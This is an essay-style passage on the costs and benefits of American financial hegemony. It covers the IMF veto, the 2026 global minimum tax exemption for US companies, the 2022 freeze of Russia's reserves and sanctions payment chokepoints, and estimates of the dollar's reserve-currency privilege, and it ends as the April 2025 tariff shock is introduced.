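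By 1973 the main currencies were floating. The IMF's Articles still required fixed exchange rates, so most of the large members were breaking the Articles for several years, until an amendment in 1978 made floating legal and ended gold's official role.

The dollar remained the main reserve currency largely because its holders had no better alternative. West Germany and Japan did not want foreigners to buy large amounts of their currencies, because that would have hurt their exporters, and sterling was weak. Oil and most other commodities were still priced in dollars, and no other market for government debt was as large as the American one.

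The United States' freedom did have drawbacks. Inflation rose, the dollar fell, and in 1978 the Treasury had to sell bonds in German marks and Swiss francs to support it. The Federal Reserve restored confidence only by raising interest rates to very high levels from 1979, under its chairman, Paul Volcker. So the adjustment that Nixon avoided in 1971 came eight years later, in a harsher form. But Americans chose its timing and terms, which the British could not do in 1956.

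### Votes at the IMF

Every member of the IMF has a quota, based loosely on the size of its economy. The quota determines how much the member pays in, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. Changes to quotas, amendments to the Articles and new issues of the IMF's own reserve asset all need 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block any of these even if the other 190 members all vote in favor.

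The IMF's founders set its highest voting threshold at 80%, when the United States had about a third of the votes. Amendments in 1969 and 1978 raised it to 85%, which preserved the US veto as the US share of votes fell. The higher threshold also gave the main western European members a veto whenever they voted together.

Ordinary loans need only a simple majority, so the veto does not cover them, and Humphrey did not rely on a formal veto in 1956. In Boughton's account, Macmillan hoped the IMF's apolitical tradition would get Britain a modest loan, but anything larger depended almost entirely on American support. The other directors seldom want to lend against the wishes of the largest contributor.

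The formal veto matters more when members want to change who has power. In 2010 they agreed to double the quotas and give China and other emerging economies a larger share, but the changes could not take effect until the US Congress approved them in December 2015. China still has only about 6% of the votes, though its economy is roughly a sixth of the world's. While it waited for the changes, China set up its own development bank, which Britain, Germany and France joined against American advice.

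### The minimum tax and the American exception

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax in every country where they make profits. The Biden administration had pushed hard for the deal, but Congress never enacted it. If a company pays less than 15% somewhere, governments can collect the difference, called a top-up tax, in a fixed order. The country where the profit arises may take it first. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country may, under the Income Inclusion Rule. If neither does, other countries where the company operates may collect it under the Undertaxed Profits Rule. This last rule let foreign governments tax American companies' profits even if Congress did nothing.

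In January 2025 President Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States. Republicans in Congress then drafted a clause that would have raised taxes on investors and companies from countries whose taxes the Republicans considered unfair. In June the other G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups from both rules, and Congress dropped the clause. According to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026), the stated reason for the exemption was that American law already taxed domestic and foreign profits robustly enough.

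The wider group of 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted the exemption on 5 January 2026. In the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2026), its secretary-general called the agreement a landmark decision. The agreement applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. Any country with a suitable tax system can qualify in principle, but as of the announcement only the United States did, according to the accounting network RSM.

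The exemption does not stop countries from charging top-up taxes on profits made within their own borders, as Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework Reaches Agreement on Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package* explains. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* describes the renewed priority for these domestic taxes as part of what other countries got in return for the exemption. Those countries also kept the right to apply the Income Inclusion Rule to American holding companies that belong to foreign groups.

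Suppose an American company earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 25% and $100 million in a tax haven that charges 3%. The global rules look at each country separately, so the company would owe a top-up of 12% on the haven profits, or $12 million. American law looks at foreign profits as a whole. The company has paid 14% on average, which is about the American minimum, so it may owe nothing more at home. Under the exemption it pays the $12 million only if the haven itself decides to charge it. A German competitor with the same profits has to pay either way. (The example ignores the deductions that both systems allow.)

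The exemption's cost to other governments is hard to estimate because it depends on whether tax havens charge their own top-up taxes. If they all did, the cost would be zero. Havens used to have a good reason to charge the tax, because another country would collect the money if they did not. That threat has gone for American companies, so a haven may now do better by keeping its rate low to attract them. Regfollower reports that critics speak of billions in lost revenue, but their claim is too loose to serve as an estimate. The OECD's 2024 estimate that the minimum tax would raise $155–192 billion a year worldwide is far above any plausible cost of the exemption, because it covers companies from every country and includes the domestic taxes that survive.

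Milin and Georges, in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, regard the result as flawed but better than abandoning the minimum tax. That seems a fair judgement of the deal on offer. The United States got its way because other governments preferred a rule with an American exception over no rule at all, and Washington could credibly threaten to leave them without one.

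### The case for restraint

The political scientist John Ikenberry has given the best-known argument that a hegemon gains by obeying rules. *After Victory* (2001) considers a state that has just won a great war and knows that its lead will shrink. If it takes whatever it wants, weaker states will resist and it will have to keep coercing them. It can instead set up institutions that limit its own power as well as theirs. Ikenberry argues that weaker states then cooperate more willingly, because they have less reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them, and that the institutions keep protecting its interests after its power has declined.

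Suez is good evidence for Ikenberry's argument. Eisenhower enforced the UN's demands against his two closest allies in the week of a presidential election. But his administration had helped to overthrow the government of Guatemala two years earlier, so it was at best selective in opposing the use of force.

The evidence from trade disputes is also mixed. In 2003 President George W. Bush lifted his tariffs on steel after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. He also faced European retaliation aimed at politically important states, so it is hard to say how much the ruling mattered. From 2017 the United States blocked the appointment of new judges to the organisation's appeals court, which stopped working in December 2019.

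Sceptics conclude that a hegemon follows rules when they require little sacrifice. I find it hard to read 1971 any other way, at least in the short run. Even so, Washington keeps seeking other countries' consent, which suggests that this consent has some value. It negotiated new exchange rates after it closed the gold window, accepted an amended treaty in 1978, and spent months reworking the tax exemption into a form that 147 governments would approve.

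The governments that give this consent are less sure that they still get enough in return. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026), the Canadian prime minister and a former governor of the Bank of England, admitted that countries like his had always known the story of a rules-based order was partly false, and that "the strongest would exempt themselves when convenient". They went along with it because American hegemony provided open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. He thinks the bargain has broken down because great powers now use tariffs, supply chains and financial infrastructure as weapons.

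"Hegemons cannot continually monetize their relationships," Carney said, because allies will diversify to protect themselves. Canada had signed twelve trade and security deals in six months, had just concluded partnerships with China and Qatar, and planned to double its defence spending by the end of the decade. Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) praised the speech as by far the best statement of its kind from a Western head of government, but called for more realism. Geography is one reason for caution, because Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024 and the new agreements will not change that quickly.

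Carney's prediction is nonetheless close to that of Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model of coercion. He conceded that this insurance is expensive and that a world of fortresses would be poorer. The cost of the insurance should be counted as part of the hegemon tax.

### Why nobody can put a price on it

Bond yields show the value of safe debt every day, but the power to make rules has no market price, and the figures that are easy to calculate are poor measures of it. The $12 million in the tax example is saved by the company, not the US Treasury. The 8% that central banks lost against gold in 1971 leaves out most of what Nixon gained, which was the freedom to fight a recession and an election without asking foreign creditors first.

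Any estimate of American influence on the rules has to compare them with the rules other countries would have written without the United States, which nobody can observe. The effect of the US veto at the IMF is especially hard to measure. Officials rarely propose a reform that they expect Washington to block, so a powerful veto may leave few votes for a researcher to count.

Using the power also changes how much it is worth. Humphrey got Britain to withdraw in exchange for a loan that Britain later repaid, and the alliance recovered. If a government made such demands every month, its allies would probably build up their reserves and look for other lenders. To measure the effect of lost trust, one would need to know how much of its extra defence spending Canada would have avoided if it still trusted American promises. Canada can report the total cost of that spending but not this share.

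## The freeze of Russia's reserves in 2022

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and its allies blocked about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. This went further than refusing to lend Britain dollars, as the United States had done during the Suez crisis, because it stopped a country from using money it had already saved. Earlier freezes of reserves, such as Iran's and Venezuela's, had involved much smaller sums.

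### What Russia had, and where

The European Union banned all transactions with the Bank of Russia, and the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia and Switzerland took similar steps. Nobody has published a full list of the assets. Brookings' *What is the status of Russia's frozen sovereign assets?* (2025) gives the sanctioning governments' estimate as $280 billion, while many experts and the Bank of Russia put the total at $300–330 billion. Caprile, Peters and Melo Almeida assumed in a European Parliament briefing, *Confiscation of immobilised Russian sovereign assets* (2025), that Luxembourg held €10 billion, but Luxembourg's ministers later put the figure at less than €10,000, according to Novinite's *Belgium Stands Alone as Other Nations Stay Silent on Russia's Frozen Assets*.

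Russia had prepared for American sanctions. In 2021 alone it cut the dollar's share of its reserves from 21.2% to 10.9%, as Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share* reports, and raised the euro's share from 29.2% to 33.9%. The Bank of Russia has never said which currencies the frozen part was in, but the Reuters reporters Fabrichnaya and Faulconbridge list its main holdings at the start of 2022. With Bloomberg's shares for gold and yuan, they give this picture:

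| Reserve asset, start of 2022 | Approximate value, $ billion | Share of reserves | Did the issuer join the freeze? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 207 | 34% | Yes |
| Gold | 132 | 22% | No issuer |
| Chinese yuan | 105 | 17% | No |
| US dollars | 67 | 11% | Yes |
| British pounds | 37 | 6% | Yes |
| Japanese yen | 36 | 6% | Yes |
| Canadian dollars | 19 | 3% | Yes |

Russia had moved reserves out of the dollar and into the euro, but the countries that issue the euro then joined the freeze. Russia could still use its yuan and the gold in its own vaults. Its reserves in the five currencies of the sanctioning countries add up to $366 billion, more than the sum Russia says it lost access to, so Russia probably held some of this money at institutions that the sanctions did not reach.

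Most of the frozen assets were in Europe, whatever their currency, and only about $5 billion was in the United States. RANE's *Using Frozen Russian Assets to Fund Ukraine* (2025) puts €185 billion at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds and transfers securities for banks and governments, €7 billion at other Belgian banks and €18 billion in France. Washington alone could have made Russia's dollars hard to spend, but Russia had three times as much in euros, which only European governments could freeze directly.

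### Where the assets stand in late 2026

Most of the assets were originally bonds, and up to 90% of them have since matured into cash. Sanctions stop Euroclear from paying this cash out, so it deposits the money with the Belgian central bank and earns interest. Euroclear made €5 billion this way in 2025, according to Belga News Agency's *Interest income on frozen Russian assets at Euroclear falls*.

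EU law treats the interest differently from the assets. The Bank of Russia has a claim on Euroclear, much as a depositor has a claim on a bank, but it does not own the cash that builds up on Euroclear's books. The EU therefore takes most of the profit without confiscating the principal. In 2024 the G7 used future profits to back loans of $50 billion to Ukraine. Euroclear has paid the EU about €6.6 billion so far, according to its *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

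Until December 2025, all 27 EU governments had to renew the freeze every six months, so one veto could have released the reserves. The Council of the EU then adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) by majority vote, under an emergency clause in the EU treaties. The regulation bans transfers of the reserves until Russia ends the war, pays reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to Europe's economy.

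The European Commission also wanted to lend the cash itself to Ukraine, which would have repaid it only if Russia paid reparations. Belgium objected because it feared it would have to bear the cost if Russia won in court or retaliated. EU leaders dropped the plan and borrowed €90 billion on the markets instead. In August 2026, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked for work on the plan to resume, as Helme (2026) reports in *Four EU states revive push to use Russia's frozen billions for Ukraine*.

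They have not succeeded so far. The EU's ambassador to Ukraine said in November that bringing the assets into talks on the next EU budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, 2026, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*). Leaders then failed on 27 November to agree on a further €45 billion loan, and *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026) reports that they will try again in mid-December. Euroclear still held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets at the end of September (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов*).

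Russia is challenging the freeze in court. A Moscow court ruled for the Bank of Russia against Euroclear in May 2026 and another court rejected Euroclear's appeal in July, but EU law does not recognise such rulings. The Bank of Russia has also asked the EU's court to annul the December regulation, as Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) describes.

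### How a government stops a payment

Freezing reserves is simple once a government has authority over the institution that holds them, but stopping a country's trade payments is more complicated. Suppose an Indian refinery owes a trader in Dubai $10 million. The refinery's bank keeps its dollars in an account at a large New York bank, called its correspondent. It sends the correspondent a payment instruction over SWIFT, which carries messages but not money. The correspondent takes $10 million from the Indian bank's account and pays it through an American clearing system to the New York correspondent of the trader's bank. The Dubai bank then credits the trader's account.

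Neither company is American and no goods enter the United States, but the money moves between two accounts in New York. American law applies there, so the US government can order either correspondent bank to block the payment.

A bank cut off from SWIFT can still send payment instructions by telex or another network, though more slowly and with more errors. Losing its correspondent account in New York is more serious, because the bank then has no practical way to make large dollar payments. In March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks, and it later added others. The EU at first spared Gazprombank because European companies used it to pay for Russian gas.

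Secondary sanctions extend this power to payments that never pass through New York. In December 2023 President Biden threatened to cut off foreign banks that handled significant business for Russia's arms industry. A Chinese bank that moved yuan for a Russian importer broke no American law, but it could still lose its dollar accounts. In early 2024 several large Chinese banks began to delay or refuse payments from Russia, including those in yuan. Russian firms turned to small regional banks that had little dollar business to lose.

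The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks, such as dollar payments, tend to concentrate on a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European law and American pressure.

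Their account explains why the United States needed allies in 2022. New York is the hub for dollar payments, but Euroclear and SWIFT are in Belgium. The power to exclude Russia therefore belonged to a coalition whose members did not all have the same interests.

### Why coercion leads countries to build alternatives

In the March 2026 version of their model of coercion, Clayton and colleagues start with the banks in each foreign country, which combine American financial services, *x*, with a home alternative, *h*:

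*output = (A·x^σ + B·h^σ)^(β/σ)*.

*σ* sets how easily one service replaces the other, and *β* sets how quickly returns diminish. *A*, the productivity of the American service, rises as banks around the world use it more, while *B* rises only with use at home. So when everyone joins the American system, it improves, and the neglected home systems remain of poor quality.

Governments move first by taxing or subsidising the two services. The hegemon then demands money, trade restrictions or political concessions, and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses. A bank will accept any demand that leaves it better off than losing access would. The hegemon's power is therefore the difference between what a bank earns with the American service and what it could earn without it.

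Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a country's banks earn 100 with American services and 60 without them. The United States can demand up to 40, which leaves the country with 60. If the country invests early in its own system and drops the American one, it might earn 70. It would then prefer leaving to keeping 60, and the United States would get nothing.

Each departure also lowers *A* for the countries that remain, which gives them more reason to leave. An earlier version of the paper from 2024 calls this a "fragmentation doom loop". In the basic model, every country ends up cutting itself off completely, and all would have been better off with neither coercion nor any defence against it.

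If the hegemon instead promised to take no more than 20, the country would keep 80 and stay. Both sides would gain if the country believed the promise, but it is hard to believe because the hegemon could still demand 40 once the country depended on the American system. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international institutions can make the promise credible, and they treat the liberal world order as a form of hegemonic statecraft. This is Ikenberry's argument in economic terms, with self-interest as the only motive.

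Full separation is an extreme result that depends on a hegemon taking everything it can. The United States has never come close to doing that with most countries, which may be one reason so few have left.

### How much power the United States has

The model also gives a way to measure power. In the 2024 version, the cost of losing access to the hegemon's service depends on three numbers: the share of a buyer's costs that goes to that type of service, *s*; the hegemon's share of the supply, *ω*; and how easily buyers can switch between suppliers, *ε*. For this kind of production function the loss is roughly

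*loss = s ÷ (ε − 1) × ln[1 ÷ (1 − ω)]*.

Suppose finance makes up 5% of costs and *ε* is 3. A hegemon that controls 95% of the supply can then inflict a loss of about 7.5%, and one that controls 85% can inflict 4.7%. A fall in its share from 50% to 40% reduces the loss only from 1.7% to 1.3%. Ten points of diversification therefore reduce the hegemon's power six times as much when it starts near a monopoly as when it starts at 50%.

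Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies often control more than 80 or 90% of the financial services that other countries use. They find that finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power comes from manufacturing. The size of the American advantage is uncertain because data on trade in financial services are poor and nobody knows exactly how easily customers could switch. If *ε* were 2 instead of 3, every loss in the example would double, but the steep fall near 100% would remain.

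The high shares belong to a coalition. If European governments stopped cooperating, the United States would lose more power than Europe's share of the market suggests.

### Gold, Chinese payments and the yuan

Central banks have bought much more gold since the freeze. The World Gold Council, an industry body, estimates that they bought over 1,000 tonnes in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, about twice the average of the decade before, and about 860 tonnes in 2025. Nobody abroad can freeze gold that a country keeps at home, but gold pays no interest. A central bank that moves $10 billion from Treasury bonds at 3% into gold gives up $300 million a year, which it can regard as the price of protection. The rise in the gold price up to 2025 earned early buyers many times the interest they gave up, so some of them may have bought for profit. Poland, the largest reported buyer in 2024, is an American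 ally with little reason to fear a freeze.

Russia and China began building their own payment systems before the freeze. Russia built a messaging network, SPFS, after the sanctions of 2014, and China opened its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) in 2015. CIPS carries messages and settles payments in yuan, though many foreign banks still send their instructions to it over SWIFT. It processed about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, up from 80 trillion yuan in 2021. CHIPS, the main private clearing system for dollars in New York, handles nearly twenty times as much.

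The yuan has gained most in China's own trade. Russian officials say that more than 90% of Russia's trade with China is now in roubles and yuan. Elsewhere the change is small. In 2025 the yuan accounted for roughly 3% of the value of payments on SWIFT, against nearly half for the dollar. SWIFT's figures miss payments that banks send only through CIPS, so they understate the yuan's use somewhat.

### Payments and savings

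The currency used for payments can change without changing the currency people save in. A Russian oil company that receives yuan and spends them on Chinese machinery doesn't need dollars, but it doesn't save any yuan either. A problem arises when one country sells much more to the other than it buys. Russia sold India far more oil than it bought Indian goods, and in May 2023 its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that Russia had billions of rupees in Indian banks that it could not use.

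A reserve currency needs a large supply of safe assets that foreigners can buy and sell freely. China restricts money crossing its border, so a foreign central bank cannot be sure of getting its savings out in a crisis. Even after the freeze, Russia found no good substitute. In April 2022 the governor of its central bank, Elvira Nabiullina, told parliament that the few countries that issue liquid reserve currencies had imposed the sanctions. Bloomberg Línea's *Russia Has Found No Place Yet to Invest Reserves After Sanctions* (2022) quotes her as "struggling to give specific suggestions".

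The United States can block other countries' trade mainly because so many international payments pass through its banks, and it can borrow cheaply mainly because foreigners hold their savings in dollars. If many countries paid each other through CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, but kept their reserves in Treasury bonds, American sanctions would weaken and American interest rates might hardly move. If they moved their reserves into gold but kept trading in dollars, the US government would pay more to borrow but could still cut a bank off from dollar payments.

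### Are sanctions wearing out the dollar?

Those who think so can point to the gold purchases, the growth of CIPS and the fall in foreigners' share of dollar bonds since 2022. Officials in the sanctioning countries share the worry. Vice President JD Vance has argued against confiscating Russia's assets because it could harm the dollar, and the European Central Bank has warned of similar harm to the euro. Europe's conduct is better evidence than these warnings. Its governments have argued for months over how to borrow for Ukraine while over €200 billion of Russian money is frozen in Brussels. Belgium's fear of lawsuits explains much of their reluctance to use that money, but some governments are evidently paying to protect the euro's reputation.

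Others argue that reserve holders have no alternative to the G7's currencies. Caprile and colleagues cite a study by the Kyiv School of Economics that found no evidence of a structural shift away from those currencies after the freeze. The euro's share of world reserves has stayed at about 20%, although euro-area institutions hold most of the frozen assets. RANE expects that lending these assets to Ukraine would do the euro little harm.

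The euro's stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the main issuers of reserve currencies joined the freeze. A central bank that feared sanctions would gain little by exchanging euros for dollars or yen. It would buy gold or yuan instead, and official gold purchases did double. But the dollar's share of reserves has fallen only slowly, and central banks bought some of the gold for reasons other than fear of sanctions.

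The evidence so far suggests that sanctions have changed how countries pay for trade more than where they keep their savings. Russia and its trading partners have built payment channels that work well enough for much of their trade, and in the model, even a small alternative can remove much of America's leverage. The lack of a rival still protects the dollar's role in savings, but that protection would weaken if China opened its bond market to foreigners or the euro area issued enough joint debt to compete with Treasury bonds. The €90 billion that the EU borrowed to avoid using Russia's money is a very small step toward joint debt on that scale.

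## What the dollar's role is worth, and the tariff shock of April 2025

Foreigners who save in dollars accept less interest than they could earn elsewhere, so economists can try to estimate what the dollar's role is worth by adding up the forgone interest. *Dollar Erosion* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) estimates the American gain at about 1% of GDP a year, worth between $18 trillion and $33 trillion if it lasted forever. Both totals depend on an interest gap of 2% that nobody can observe directly. The observable part of the gap has been shrinking since 2023. In April 2025 the dollar and Treasury bonds fell together during a market panic, although investors normally buy both in a panic.

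### The yearly gain

The calculation starts with foreign holdings of safe American debt at the end of 2016. Safe public debt, meaning Treasury and federal agency bonds not held by the Federal Reserve, came to 94% of American GDP, and foreigners owned 39% of it. Safe private debt, such as bank deposits and highly rated corporate bonds, came to 111% of GDP, and foreigners owned 14% of it. Together, these foreign holdings equalled about 52% of GDP.

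*seigniorage = foreign holdings × interest gap = 52% × 2% = 1.04% of GDP a year*

For an economy of about $30.5 trillion, that is some $317 billion a year. About 70% of it goes to the government and its agencies, and the rest to banks and companies that borrow in dollars. In a January 2026 version, Jiang and colleagues left out corporate bonds, which lowered measured foreign holdings to 45% of GDP and the yearly gain to 0.9%.

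### If foreign demand disappeared

*Dollar Erosion* compares two steady states of a model with two countries, each producing its own goods. In one, foreigners want dollar bonds as much as they have in the past. In the other, foreigners have no special desire for them, but Americans still do.

In the model's first world, the United States borrows at 0.5% after inflation and lends abroad at 2.5%. The profit lets Americans buy more from foreigners than they sell to them, by about 1% of GDP every year. Since Americans spend most of their money on American goods, their extra spending makes those goods more expensive relative to foreign ones, so the dollar is strong in real terms. When the profit disappears, trade has to balance, which requires the dollar to fall by 8.8%. The fall is large compared with the loss of 1% of GDP because trade is only a small part of the American economy in the model,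 and exports have to grow by about a sixth to close the gap.

Americans would also have to hold about a third more of the bonds than before, and they would want higher interest for doing so. The government's real interest rate would rise by 0.87 percentage points and the private real rate by 0.72. If public debt equals a year's GDP, the government would eventually need almost another 0.9% of GDP each year to keep its debt ratio steady.

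The fall in the dollar is much less certain than the rise in interest rates. Jiang and colleagues tried several variants, and NBER's summary of the paper reports a further one in which Americans consume fewer traded goods:

| Assumption | Real fall in the dollar | Rise in the government's real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.8% | 0.87 points |
| Americans switch more readily between home and foreign goods | 5.1% | 0.87 points |
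| Output can change | 3.5% | 0.85 points |
| Smaller interest gap (1.47%), less flexible demand for bonds | 6.5% | 1.08 points |
| Smaller share of traded goods in consumption | at least 17% | about 0.9 points |

These are long-run results. The model leaves out the transition, during which panic selling could push the dollar well below its final level. It also assumes that foreigners who give up dollars do not buy another country's bonds instead, so interest rates in the rest of the world do not change.

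### Why the total runs from $18 trillion to $33 trillion

Jiang and colleagues twice convert the yearly gain into a total by dividing it by the discount rate minus the growth rate, much as Chen and colleagues valued budget surpluses.

The first calculation uses American data from 1947 to 2020. The discount rate is 4.68%, which is a safe rate of 1.68% plus a premium of 3% for the risk that the economy does badly. Growth is 2.95%, so the difference is 1.73%. Dividing 1.04% of GDP by 1.73% gives 60% of GDP, or about $18 trillion.

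Jiang and colleagues' second estimate uses forecasts by the investment firm AQR. The safe rate is 1.7% and growth is 1.8%. AQR expects shares to earn 1.6 points more than safe assets, and Jiang and colleagues assume that GDP is two-thirds as risky as shares, so the risk premium is 1.07 points. The difference between the discount rate and growth shrinks to 0.97 points, and the value rises to 107% of GDP, or $33 trillion.

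The total is higher in the second calculation only because the risk premium drops from 3% to about 1%. Growth is slower, which by itself would reduce the value. With AQR's forecasts and the old premium, the difference would be 2.9% and the privilege would be worth about $11 trillion. The 3% premium comes from *The US Public Debt Valuation Puzzle* (2024), in which Jiang, Lustig and two other economists used it to value the American government's expected surpluses. Anyone who uses the lower premium to reach $33 trillion should also apply it to those surpluses, which would raise their value.

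Both totals assume that the privilege would otherwise last forever, although the Dutch and the British each lost theirs. A 1% chance each year of losing it adds one percentage point to the discount rate. That alone reduces the $33 trillion total to about $16 trillion and the $18 trillion total to about $12 trillion.

### How solid is the 2%?

Economists measure the premium on Treasury bonds by comparing a one-year Treasury with a one-year bond from another rich country's government. They add a contract that swaps the foreign bond's payments into dollars, so that exchange rates cannot affect the result. Between 1988 and 2017, the foreign bonds yielded on average 0.22 percentage points more, about a ninth of the 2% in the calculation.

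The other 178 basis points come from a model that three of the four economists published in 2021. The swapped foreign bond also pays out in dollars, so if foreigners value any safe claim on dollars, whoever issues it, both bonds carry that value and the spread between them doesn't capture it. The economists infer the missing part from the exchange rate, which moves much more when the measured spread changes than the spread alone would explain. The reasoning is plausible, but if something else moves the dollar at the same times, the 2% estimate is too high.

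Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo, who studied how investors in many countries divide their savings, arrived at about 1.5%. That is also the top of the range Maggiori gives for the safety premium. Keeping everything else the same, the three gaps give these values:

| Interest gap | Yearly gain, % of GDP | Yearly gain, $ billion | Value with 1947–2020 data | Value with AQR's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
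| 2.00% | 1.04 | 317 | $18 trillion | $33 trillion |
| 1.47% | 0.76 | 233 | $13 trillion | $24 trillion |
| 0.22% | 0.11 | 35 | $2 trillion | $3.6 trillion |

The other results also shrink. If they shrink in proportion, a gap of 22 basis points implies that losing the reserve role would lower the dollar by about 1% and raise interest rates by about a tenth of a point. Even the 0.87 points in the main version depend on the 2% premium. The best evidence on how bond supply affects the premium comes from a study in which the premium averaged 0.47%, and Jiang and colleagues multiplied that study's estimate by more than four to fit their 2%.

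The low estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out whatever foreigners pay for the safety of the dollar in general. But the estimates vary so widely that "$33 trillion" is best read as the top of a range that starts in the low trillions.

### Other ways to count the privilege

Estimates of seigniorage vary partly because economists count different things. In a May 2025 speech, which Jia published in *Miao Yanliang*, the CICC strategist Miao cites a calculation of $60.3 billion for 2022, or about 0.2% of American GDP, and other studies that put the gain at 0.7% in 2009 and 1% in 2012. His own figure is over 2%. He assumes that 4% inflation erodes the value of the $16 trillion held outside the United States, which costs the holders more than $600 billion a year. His figure looks too high because most of those dollar deposits pay interest that offsets some of the inflation, and Miao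 concedes that banks outside the United States, which create many of these dollars, keep part of the gain.

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Hélène Rey compared what Americans earn on everything they own abroad with what foreigners earn on everything they own in the United States. Between 1952 and 2004, Americans' returns were higher by about two percentage points a year, and by more than three after 1973. Stephanie Curcuru, Tomas Dvorak and Francis Warnock later attributed much of that difference to mismatched data on holdings and income.

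More recently the comparison has turned against the United States. In *The End of Privilege*, Andrew Atkeson, Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri found that American share prices have risen much more than foreign ones since 2007. Foreigners own a lot of American shares, so much of the gain went to them. This is consistent with Miao's figures, in which foreigners' share of American equities rose from 26.7% in 2016 to 29.9% in 2024, and America's net income from foreign investments fell from nearly $100 billion a year to zero.

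These results do not contradict *Dollar Erosion*, which covers only safe debt. The Treasury can borrow cheaply from a Japanese insurer in the same year that a Norwegian fund earns high returns on American technology shares. But the old picture of the United States as a banker, borrowing cheaply and investing profitably abroad, now describes only part of its accounts.

### The case that the dollar is a burden

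In *A User's Guide to Restructuring the Global Trading System* (November 2024), Miran argued that the dollar's reserve role hurts American exporters. He traced America's economic imbalances to "persistent dollar overvaluation that prevents the balancing of international trade", which he blamed on central banks that buy dollars for their reserves at almost any price.

Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University, makes the related argument that the dollar's role hurts American industry. In his account, countries such as China hold down household incomes and so produce more than they consume. They invest the surplus savings in the United States because its markets are large and open. The United States then has to run a matching trade deficit, so its manufacturers shrink and it must accept either higher unemployment or more debt. Pettis thinks American workers and producers would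 gain if the dollar lost its role, while banks and the foreign-policy establishment would lose.

The modelled overvaluation of 8.8% gives some support to both of them, since it means reserve demand does make the dollar more expensive. But it is too small to be the root of the problem. The reserve role accounts for a trade deficit of about 1% of GDP, while the actual deficit in 2024 was about 3%. The dollar also moves by that much for other reasons. Strohecker and Ranasinghe reported for Reuters that it fell by more than 10% against a basket of major currencies in the first half of 2025, which is more than the whole overvaluation in the main version of the model.

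History also supports Rogoff's objection that a dominant dollar is not always a strong one. Phenomenal World's *Monetizing Primacy* (2025) points out that the dollar kept its role even though it fell for long stretches in the 1970s, from 1986 to 1994 and from 2002 to 2008. In the last period, the American deficit grew to a record size as the dollar fell, which is hard to explain if foreign demand for dollars causes both the deficit and the dollar's strength.

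Miao disputes that the issuer of a reserve currency must run deficits. Foreigners can acquire dollars through American investment and lending abroad as well as through American imports. The United States ran surpluses for nearly three decades after 1945, when the dollar was already the main reserve currency, and Britain did so before 1914. He blames today's deficits mainly on low household saving and government borrowing. This answers the claim that an issuer must run deficits, but Pettis can reply that Americans save less partly because so much foreign money is available to borrow.

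Losses in crises are the easiest burden to compare with the gain from the dollar's role. Gourinchas, Rey and Andreolli put the American loss of 2007–09 at about 14% of GDP. Seigniorage of 1.04% of GDP a year would take more than 13 years to cover that loss, and seigniorage of 0.11% would take more than 120. But some of the loss came from foreign shares, and Americans earn a separate return for the risk of holding those.

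The dollar's role seems to benefit Americans on balance, but not equally. In the version of the model where output can change, losing that role would raise US exports but cut Americans' consumption by 2.5%. A machine-tool maker in Ohio might well gain from a cheaper dollar, while its neighbours would pay more for imports and mortgages.

### Miran's user fee

Miran wanted to keep the dollar's role but have other countries pay for it, along with American military protection. According to Phenomenal World, he suggested that allies could exchange their short-term Treasury bills for long-term bonds at below-market interest, or that they "could simply write checks to the Treasury". Allies have made such payments before, contributing so much towards the cost of the 1991 Gulf War that the United States briefly ran a current-account surplus.

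He also proposed a user fee on foreign governments and central banks that hold Treasury bonds, which the Treasury would collect by withholding part of their interest. The fee would make a hidden part of the hegemon tax explicit. A central bank with $10 billion in bonds at 3% receives $300 million a year in interest. A 10% fee on that interest would take $30 million, reducing the effective rate to 2.7%.

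The fee is financially unattractive for the United States. If foreign official holders own $4 trillion of Treasury bonds paying 3% interest, it would bring in $12 billion a year. But if foreigners became less keen to buy, and the interest rate on a total debt of $30 trillion eventually rose by only four basis points, the extra interest would cancel that revenue. Investors accept low interest on Treasury bonds because they expect payment in full, and a fee would undermine that expectation. It would also give governments that already worry about sanctions another reason to save elsewhere. By Miao's account, Miran has since withdrawn the idea of taxing foreign holders and denied that the United States would give up its reserve role.

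### 1 to 21 April 2025

President Trump announced high tariffs on many countries on 2 April 2025, which he called "Liberation Day". China retaliated on 4 April. The VIX, an index of how much investors expect American shares to swing, rose from 22 on 1 April to 52 on 8 April. On 9 April, after a sharp rise in bond yields, Trump suspended most of the new tariffs for 90 days.

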